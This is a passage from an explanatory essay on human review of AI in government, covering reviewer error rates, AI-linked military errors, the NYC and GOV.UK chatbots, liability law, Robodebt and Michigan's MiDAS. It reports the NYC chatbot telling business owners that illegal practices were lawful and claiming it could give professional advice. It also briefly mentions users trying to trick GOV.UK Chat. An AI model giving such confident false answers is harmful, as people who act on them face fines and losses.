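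| No review | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 38 | 69 | 184 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 26 | 49 | 136 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 13 | 25 | 68 |

A hurried review of a fairly good system leaves more errors than no review, and even a thorough review adds errors when the system is wrong only 1% of the time. But the table counts all errors equally, and they seldom do equal harm. If the system's errors cut off benefits from people who need them, while the reviewers' errors mostly give benefits to people who narrowly fail to qualify, the office may well prefer the 49 wrong decisions that remain after review to the original 50.

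The table also overstates how well review works for accurate systems, because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading case files is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 99 correct letters in a row probably reads the next one less carefully.

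Reviewing fewer cases may work better. Suppose the office can pick out 200 files that contain 40 of the 50 errors, perhaps by flagging those where a second model gives a different answer from the first. Spending thirty minutes on each takes 100 hours and leaves about 24 wrong decisions, roughly as many as remain when staff spend 500 hours reading every file. The other ten errors go unreviewed, so the office would also need to check a random sample of the remaining files to find out what the flagging misses.

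### A care plan, a ship and a school

Reviewers caught an AI error in two recent cases, though only narrowly in one. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. One described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if she had not read it, her client might not have received the right care plan. The story is second-hand, and nobody knows how many such summaries go unread. The check was easy because the social worker had the assessment to compare with the summary.

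The other error went much further before anyone caught it. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format. Aircraft were already in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

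CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources and does not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon and US Central Command had been asked for comment but had not replied when the story appeared. If the account is accurate, the analyst's review and the review by the commanders who first acted on the report both failed. The standard format probably made this more likely, because it made the report look as if someone had already checked it. Sources cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* said similar errors had happened before, and the military has no common rules for catching them.

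Nobody caught the error in time in the Iranian city of Minab, where two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US military had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, although the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*).

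AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation relied on sources involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-assisted targeting software, then included it among its recommended targets. The sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

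*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the blame elsewhere, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. People had left the database out of date, and a planner using it without AI could have listed the same building. The Pentagon had not published its findings by October 23, so outsiders do not know whether, or for how long, anyone checked this target.

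According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, so nobody had to judge a target in 86 seconds, but former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

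More time would have helped only if reviewers had looked beyond the military's own records. An Associated Press analysis of satellite images and public maps, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school had once been part of the neighbouring base but had been fenced off and converted more than a decade earlier. A reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with the database behind it would have found that they agreed. The social worker and the officials who stopped the boarding had instead checked the original material.

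The Yeshiva World, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the military has since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian, but it cannot correct the official databases. Nobody has published data on whether the changes reduce errors.

### Changes to review that have measured support

One way to improve human review is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI on how to make meals healthier. Those who had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice and an explanation. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most, and participants disliked the designs that worked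 best. An office that adopts such a design should therefore expect complaints, and should probably require it rather than leave the choice to each officer.

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested whether an extra click changes how people use a language model. Participants answering questions on some topics had to click a button that reminded them of their own expertise before they could see the model's answer. They consulted the model less on those topics, with little change in accuracy. They also behaved differently on topics without the button, so an agency adding such a step would need to check for side effects.

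Reviewers also do better when they know that someone will check their accuracy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that this kind of accountability reduces automation bias, and that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. In their experiment on accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that the improvement came from making people answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. An office that judges reviewers by how many files they close is rewarding volume instead.

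Officials should be able to reject an AI recommendation with little effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A permit office could let an officer reject a recommendation with one click and a short reason, and have a colleague work out the right answer later.

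Offices can also plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. In later image-search experiments, people missed fewer rare items after Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave them short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. No one has shown that this works as well for benefit files or refusal letters, and the office would have to remove every planted error before a letter went out. But planting errors would let the office estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it needs to know to judge whether reading every file prevents more errors than it adds.

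## Government chatbots that give the public wrong advice

An official who reviews an AI-drafted refusal can stop it before it reaches the café owner. But if the owner asks a chatbot on the city's website a question, nobody at the city reads the answer before she acts on it. She may then break the law by following advice the city published.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

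In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY published the results of their tests of New York City's AI chatbot. It had answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal, and so is the third except in rare circumstances. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes tests by the Associated Press, in which the chatbot wrongly answered that an employer could fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut off dreadlocks.

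The journalists chose their questions, so these tests show how serious the errors could be but not how common they were. The chatbot's answers also varied. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, the chatbot answered with a firm "no". Reporters then asked the same question twice and got two very different replies.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice". When The Markup asked whether the chatbot could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, the city's technology office defended the tool as a clearly marked pilot that told users to double-check its responses. Such a warning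 is of limited use to a shop owner, who would have little need for the chatbot if she could easily check each answer against the city code.

The city later improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, and made visitors accept its limitations before using it. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap and called the chatbot "functionally unusable", as reported in The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down. The wider MyCity project had cost $100 million, and the city's chief auditor concluded that it was "poorly managed" (New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*).

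Press scrutiny and an election led to the chatbot's closure, since a member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reporting and brought it to him. But this took 22 months, and the closure did not help anyone who had already followed the chatbot's advice. The Markup did not identify a business that the city had fined for following that advice, and the number of owners who acted on a wrong answer is unknown.

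### Britain's GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service measured the accuracy of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in two pilots before offering it widely. More than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026). Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, an improvement the agency credits to its data scientists and better underlying models.

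The agency's assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, so many of the remaining 10% are partly right. These answers can still do harm if they leave out the exception that applies to the person asking.

The chatbot also leaves some questions unanswered. It answers 88% of those within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to these answers, then 1,000 such questions would produce

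- 880 × 0.90 = 792 accurate answers
- 880 × 0.10 = 88 flawed answers
- 120 questions without an answer.

The 120 people who get no answer know they have to look elsewhere, but most of the 88 who get a wrong answer do not. An agency that raises the answer rate without improving accuracy moves people from the first group to the second.

Several design choices limit error. According to the Government Digital Service's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the software searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for passages related to the question and instructs a Claude model to answer only from those. A language model then checks the draft before the user sees it. Each answer links to its source pages, and the chatbot can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. The agency also accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds because the more accurate models were slower.

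MyCity's chatbot was also supposed to draw on official pages, so using good sources is not enough. It relied on much weaker models, from 2023 and 2024. Measurement probably mattered as well, because it let the British agency find errors itself instead of reading about them in the press. The agency's satisfaction figures are less informative. The 73% who found its chatbot useful seem to come from a survey with only 45 responses, and people may be satisfied with a wrong answer if it is fluent.

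In March 2026 the agency announced that it would open the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app, then test it on the website later in the year. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) now lists it as an "experimental AI tool". Users must accept the terms in Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which include "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers."

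### Chatbots in US states and on America.gov

Few American agencies have published comparable figures. *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in which Tzuhao Chen and Mila Gasco-Hernandez interviewed officials from 22 US state agencies that use chatbots. Some agencies reported fewer calls and emails, while others found that demand had only moved from one channel to another. The clearest benefit was that staff learned what people ask and how they word it, which led several agencies to rewrite their websites. These are officials' accounts of their own tools, and they do not establish how often the public got a correct answer.

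The US federal government launched a much larger chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, and draws on about 29,000 government websites, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). For now it only answers questions and links to official pages, but according to the site, people will be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare and passports in 2027. Some of its answers about politics changed within hours of the launch. An answer about eligibility for a benefit could change just as fast, and a person who had relied on the old answer would need her own copy to prove what it said.

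### Who bears the loss

At a panel in March 2024, New York's commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, alluded to a dispute over wrong information from an Air Canada chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said. He was worried about losing the public's trust, but it is also true that under US law a government can almost never be held liable for its chatbot's wrong advice.

Under a doctrine called estoppel, courts can sometimes stop a person or company from going back on a statement that someone else has reasonably relied on. The US Supreme Court has made estoppel almost impossible to use against the federal government.

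In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers wanted to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the government insurer's local agents that they were replanting 400 of those acres, where winter wheat had been growing, and the agents assured them that the whole crop qualified. Drought then destroyed most of it. The insurer refused to pay for the replanted acres because its published regulations excluded them. The Court ruled five to four for the insurer, reasoning that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect every farmer to know what was in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules.

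Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder on a disability pension, wanted to take on extra work as a school bus driver and asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office gave him an out-of-date form and a rule that Congress had replaced several years earlier. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided, and Congress had not provided for a pension in his circumstances.

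The Court also had practical reasons. If officials' mistakes could create a right to public money, a careless or corrupt official could override Congress. Agencies that had to pay for their errors might also give the public less advice. Both concerns apply to chatbots. Users made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into improper responses during its pilots, and nobody should get a pension by tricking a chatbot. But a rule could exclude people who do this and still protect someone like Richmond, who asked an honest question.

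A person misled by a federal agency can't easily sue for compensation, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation.

British courts are more generous. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, they can hold a public body to its promise if breaking it would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home for severely disabled people because it had promised the residents that they could live there for life. But the conditions are strict. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a tax case, the court held that the taxpayer must have disclosed all the relevant facts and that the official statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". A chatbot that warns of possible mistakes beside every answer will rarely satisfy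 the second condition. A public body also usually cannot bind itself to do something the law forbids.

The company in Kim's example had no such protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. A linked page on the airline's website stated the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He won C$650.88 in damages,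 plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts.

### A shopkeeper who stopped taking cash

Suppose a shopkeeper asks her city's chatbot whether she can stop accepting cash, and it answers yes. She spends $600 on card readers. A month later an inspector fines her $1,000, because the city has a law like New York's that requires shops to take cash. The chatbot's page had a general warning about errors.

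| Rule applied | The $1,000 fine | The $600 for card readers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rule (*Merrill*, *Richmond*) | She probably pays | She bears the cost |
| British legitimate expectation | She probably pays, unless a court finds enforcement unfair | She probably bears the cost, though an ombudsman may recommend compensation |
| Company rule (*Moffatt*) | The city may have to compensate her | The city probably has to compensate her |

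The American result is slightly less certain than it looks. *Richmond* concerned money leaving the Treasury, whereas she only wants to avoid paying a fine. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court also held that a state may not convict people for doing what its officials had told them was lawful. But that case involved criminal convictions, and most fines on shops are civil.

These federal rulings do not directly govern a city, but New York's courts are just as strict. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had mistakenly issued a permit for an apartment tower taller than zoning rules allowed. The state's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the extra floors, and the developer later had to demolish twelve storeys.

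In Britain, the shopkeeper would do best to challenge the enforcement itself. In 1997 judges stopped Brent council in London from prosecuting a company for putting up advertising hoardings, because the council's planning officers had told the company it did not need consent. But the shopkeeper would have to persuade a court to treat a chatbot's answer like an officer's, despite the warning.

Under the *Moffatt* rule, the fine would still stand, but she could claim the money back as damages. Courts are sometimes reluctant to let people recover a fine in this way. The warning would be another obstacle, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not have to consider.

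Canadian law has a defence that suits her case better than any of these. In *Lévis v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a person can escape conviction for a regulatory offence if she reasonably relied on wrong legal advice from an appropriate official. The defence leaves the law in force and protects only people who sought advice before acting. A court would still have to decide whether a city's chatbot counts as an official.

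### Guidance that binds only the citizen

The shopkeeper's answer was false. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, are more concerned about answers that are right for most people. They surveyed automated guidance tools across the federal government and interviewed the officials who run them. In *Automated Agencies* (2023), they call what they found "simplexity", a clear and simple explanation of law that remains complicated. A legislature can simplify a rule by abolishing its exceptions, but when an agency merely leaves them out of its explanation, they still apply.

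The IRS, the US tax authority, offers an Interactive Tax Assistant that leads taxpayers through set questions to an answer. When a hypothetical user asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home health aide as a medical expense, the tool answers that she cannot. That is arguably wrong in her unusual circumstances, according to TaxProf Blog's *Exceptional Cases* (2025). Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS chose answers that are correct for most taxpayers and accepted that some would get a wrong one.

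If she follows the tool, she pays too much tax and will probably never find out. If the tool errs in her favour, the IRS can still demand the tax. A richer taxpayer with the same expenses can ask an accountant, who knows about the exception. Blank and Osofsky therefore call such guidance "practically binding" on most of the public, although it does not bind the agency. All the officials they interviewed agreed that users had no legal right to rely on it. Some doubted that anyone did rely on it, since a person who wants to take a legal position still has to fill in a form. That is unconvincing, because people often use the tool to find out what to put on the form.

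The officials were confident that their answers were correct because staff and lawyers had approved each one in advance. Lawsky points out in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that the tools then in use selected from "prewritten text". GOV.UK Chat writes a new answer each time, so no official has approved the exact words, which makes it more important to keep a copy of each answer. None of the agencies that Blank and Osofsky studied published an archive of past answers or appeared to plan one.

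Their research was for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. ACUS adopted twenty recommendations in June 2022. Its *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that answers that seem personal may lead users to rely on them too much. Agencies should keep the tools accurate and current, and make sure that people understand the limits of the guidance and do not rely on it "to their detriment", in the words of an ACUS summary. This is sensible but hard to achieve with a warning, because agencies offer such tools mainly so that people will act on the answers.

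In their own article, Blank and Osofsky also propose that agencies

- tell users when an answer departs from the formal law or when the law is unsettled
- publish an archive that explains each change to the answers
- let users download a written record of the exchange
- let users rely on general statements, those that do not depend on their own answers to questions, to bind the agency
- accept reasonable reliance on any of the tool's guidance as a defence against penalties.

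*Richmond* limits the fourth proposal, because an agency cannot pay a benefit that Congress has not authorised, whatever its chatbot answered. The last proposal is easier to adopt and would do the most for the shopkeeper. Under a similar rule already in US tax law, the IRS must cancel a penalty caused by an employee's wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing and supplied accurate information. Congress could extend that rule to chatbots, and a city council could write one for its own fines.

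Agencies have mostly moved toward making users responsible for checking chatbot answers. Montana CSI's *Terms of Service* for the state insurance and securities regulator's chatbot requires users to verify everything independently and offers all responses "as-is". The regulator records the conversations and warns that they may be public records, so a misled user could at least try to obtain them as evidence.

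### Compared with a human helpline

Defenders of these chatbots reply that critics compare them with perfect advice, when the alternative is often a wrong answer from a clerk or an unanswered call. People gave the bad advice in both *Merrill* and *Richmond*. During one recent tax season, callers to the IRS had about a one in nine chance of getting through, according to a news report that Blank and Osofsky cite.

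Human helplines can be less accurate than GOV.UK Chat. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 420 test calls to the helpline for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The staff, who worked from written scripts, answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately. The other 10% produced no answer. By the rough calculation above, GOV.UK Chat's equivalent figures are 79%, 9% and 12%. The comparison is only approximate because the questions and the marking differed, but on these figures it is hard to argue that a well-tested chatbot is worse than the service it supplements.

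Without a government chatbot, many people would ask a commercial one. The magazine Governing says ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are becoming "the front door to public services", whether governments planned for it or not. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

Comparing MyCity's chatbot with the help otherwise available would not have justified its use in 2024, because a business owner who got no answer about workers' tips would have been better off than one who was told to take them. A chatbot can also repeat the same mistake to thousands of people before anyone notices, while a confused clerk misleads only her own callers. But an agency can correct a chatbot for everyone at once, and it can use the chatbot's logs to identify which users received the wrong answer. It should warn those users where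 it can.

The defence is a good reason to offer a chatbot, but it doesn't justify making users pay for its mistakes. It was also unfair when clerks' errors cost people like Richmond money. The best rule would cancel fines for anyone who asked an honest question, followed the answer and can produce a copy of it, but require them to obey the law from then on. The cost would be modest. Cancelling a hundred fines of $1,000 would have cost New York about a sixth of the nearly $600,000 it reportedly spent on building the chatbot's foundations. The city's case for collecting such fines would have been especially weak after March 2024, when it knew about the errors and chose to keep the chatbot online.

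## Who is held responsible when an automated system wrongs people

If a shopkeeper is fined because of a chatbot's wrong answer, the city can cancel the fine without deciding who was at fault. But when a government has used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of debts or fraud, cancelling the demands is not enough. Those people need their money back, and many also want to know who did this to them and what will happen to those responsible. Some philosophers argue that if a machine determined the outcome, there may be no one to blame.

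### Why it can be hard to find someone to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. A programmer who writes every rule can usually do both. But when a machine changes its own rules as it learns from experience, as some do, neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. On the ordinary view, neither is then responsible, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

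The problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes, is an older difficulty that arises even without automation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had no part in the wrong, or the organisation as a whole, which lets everyone in it escape blame. He would ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped cause the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. Ignorance does not excuse an official who ought to have known better.

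The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, people will blame the nearest human, who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they take the blame and the system keeps its reputation. In the permit office, that operator would be the officer who has two minutes to check each refusal that a chatbot drafts.

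Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, result from design decisions about the technology and the institution around it, not from AI by itself. People decide, for example, whether a system keeps records and whether the staff who use it can check that it works. Schmitz and Bryson want any design that lets responsibility disappear to look plainly negligent. They add that a chain of accountability has to end with people, because penalties work on officials, who value their jobs and their freedom.

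If Schmitz and Bryson are right, a thorough investigator should be able to identify the people who made the decisions. Scandals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands are a fair test of their claim, because investigators eventually examined all of them closely.

### The sum behind Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the totals employers had given the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the period it covered.

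Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While on benefits, she correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

- Her real earnings for the year are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
- Averaging gives A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight.

The department now assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no income. Under a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to A$500 − (0.5 × A$900) = A$50. The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

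Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had a debt of this kind. She worked full-time for half a year, then stopped to study on a student benefit, but the department averaged her pay over the whole year, according to her evidence in The Conversation.

The department had good reason to expect such errors. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

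The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how much the department changed its procedure. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They examined about 20,000 files a year, chose those most likely to involve an overpayment, and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. People who confirmed the employer's total online were no safer, because nobody warned them that the department would average it. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people use the website.

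The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. Those sums leave out much of the harm. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told AAP that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. Her family then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that some people went without food and others took their own lives.

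### Five years of legal warnings

Officials in two departments knew, or could easily have found out, that averaging was probably unlawful. Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it.

| Date | Source of the warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services | Human Services removed averaging from the description of the proposal, which went to Cabinet with a statement that it needed no new law |
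| From 2017 | Tribunal members who set aside individual debts | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging in others |
| August 2018 | Draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz | Social Services never had the draft completed and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | Human Services recalculated the debt in one court case to avoid a ruling, but agreed to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion |
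| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017, when he asked whether it was lawful. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging and at first withheld the one from 2014. When he pressed for it, officials falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the proposal to address the lawyers' concerns. He did not question the legal basis for averaging in his report, which ministers cited for years as proof that the scheme was sound. An oversight body that asks about a scheme's legality but accepts a false answer can do more harm than one that never asks, because its reputation makes the scheme more credible.

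In her July 2023 report, royal commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. Her inquiry took evidence from 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents.

### What happened to the people who ran it

With that evidence, investigators could say in some detail who had done what. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, announced that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, was responsible for 12 of the breaches. Among other things, she had failed to make sure the department sought legal advice, and had restarted averaging in August 2017 when she knew or should have known the debts might be wrong. Her successor,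 Renée Leon, was responsible for 13. She had told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain".

Neither woman faced a penalty, because both had left the public service and the law allows no sanction against former officials. If they apply for federal work within five years, they must disclose the findings when asked. Only four of the ten other people still worked for the government. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for these four. One of them retired before the sanction took effect. The commission did not publicly name any of the ten.

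The commission also pointed out that having the idea did not breach the code. All the breaches concerned what officials did or failed to do afterwards. This supports Schmitz and Bryson's view of where responsibility lies. A bad proposal became a scandal because particular people omitted averaging from a document, left a legal opinion in draft or misled an investigator.

In a separate inquiry, the National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people for corruption. It announced on March 11, 2026, in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled officials at Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four,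 including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to be tried. Both made important admissions to the commission's investigators, but prosecutors may not use a witness's statements to investigators against that witness. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that without those admissions there would be reasonable doubt about what each man knew or did. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, includes both explaining oneself and facing consequences. The rule against using the admissions helped investigators get an explanation, but it also made criminal punishment, the most serious consequence, much harder to impose.

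Morrison's case depended on ignorance, the excuse that Thompson examined. He signed a briefing in February 2015 that said the plan would need a change in the law. Within two weeks, officials had prepared a version for Cabinet that said it would not. The royal commission referred him to the anti-corruption body for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled, but that body attributed to the departments his failure to see that the advice was misleading, AAP reported. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as a rejection of the royal commission's main findings about him.

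Ministers have to rely on their departments for legal advice, and the inquiry gave good reasons to think officials had hidden the problem. But avoiding corruption is a low standard. A careful minister who had read in February that a new law was needed could have asked in March why it no longer was. The Public Service Commission held officials to a stricter standard when it rejected "but I wasn't told" as an excuse.

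The inquiries also disagreed about Withnell. The royal commission concluded that he had intended to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption investigators thought that two colleagues might have persuaded him by then that no new law was needed, so they found only that he had misled the other department. The problem of many hands remained even after investigators had seen a very large number of documents, though it had shrunk from not knowing who was involved to disagreeing about one man's state of mind.

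### What the victims received

The evidence about officials also led to more compensation. The government settled a class action in 2020 and paid claimants about A$112 million in 2022, on top of the refunds. When the case settled, the claimants' lawyers had not seen important documents that the royal commission later obtained. They then challenged the settlement as unfair, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new deal on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

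About 125,000 people registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each before the company that financed the lawsuit takes its commission, though most will probably get less. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for many people who had paid false debts, and up to A$50,000 for people who could prove an injury. Close relatives of someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the debt materially contributed to the death. Fixed payments were due to begin in October 2026, but the lawyers do not expect to start paying individually assessed claims until mid-2028. The government has not admitted liability.

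The New Daily reported that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained it was meant to save A$1.7 billion.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the records conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If a claimant did not reply in time, the system could issue a fraud finding that no employee had reviewed. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

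Claimants alleged in court that the software also spread earnings evenly over three-month periods. If so, Michigan made the same mistake as Australia at almost the same time.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the preceding two years. The results were very bad:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
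|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
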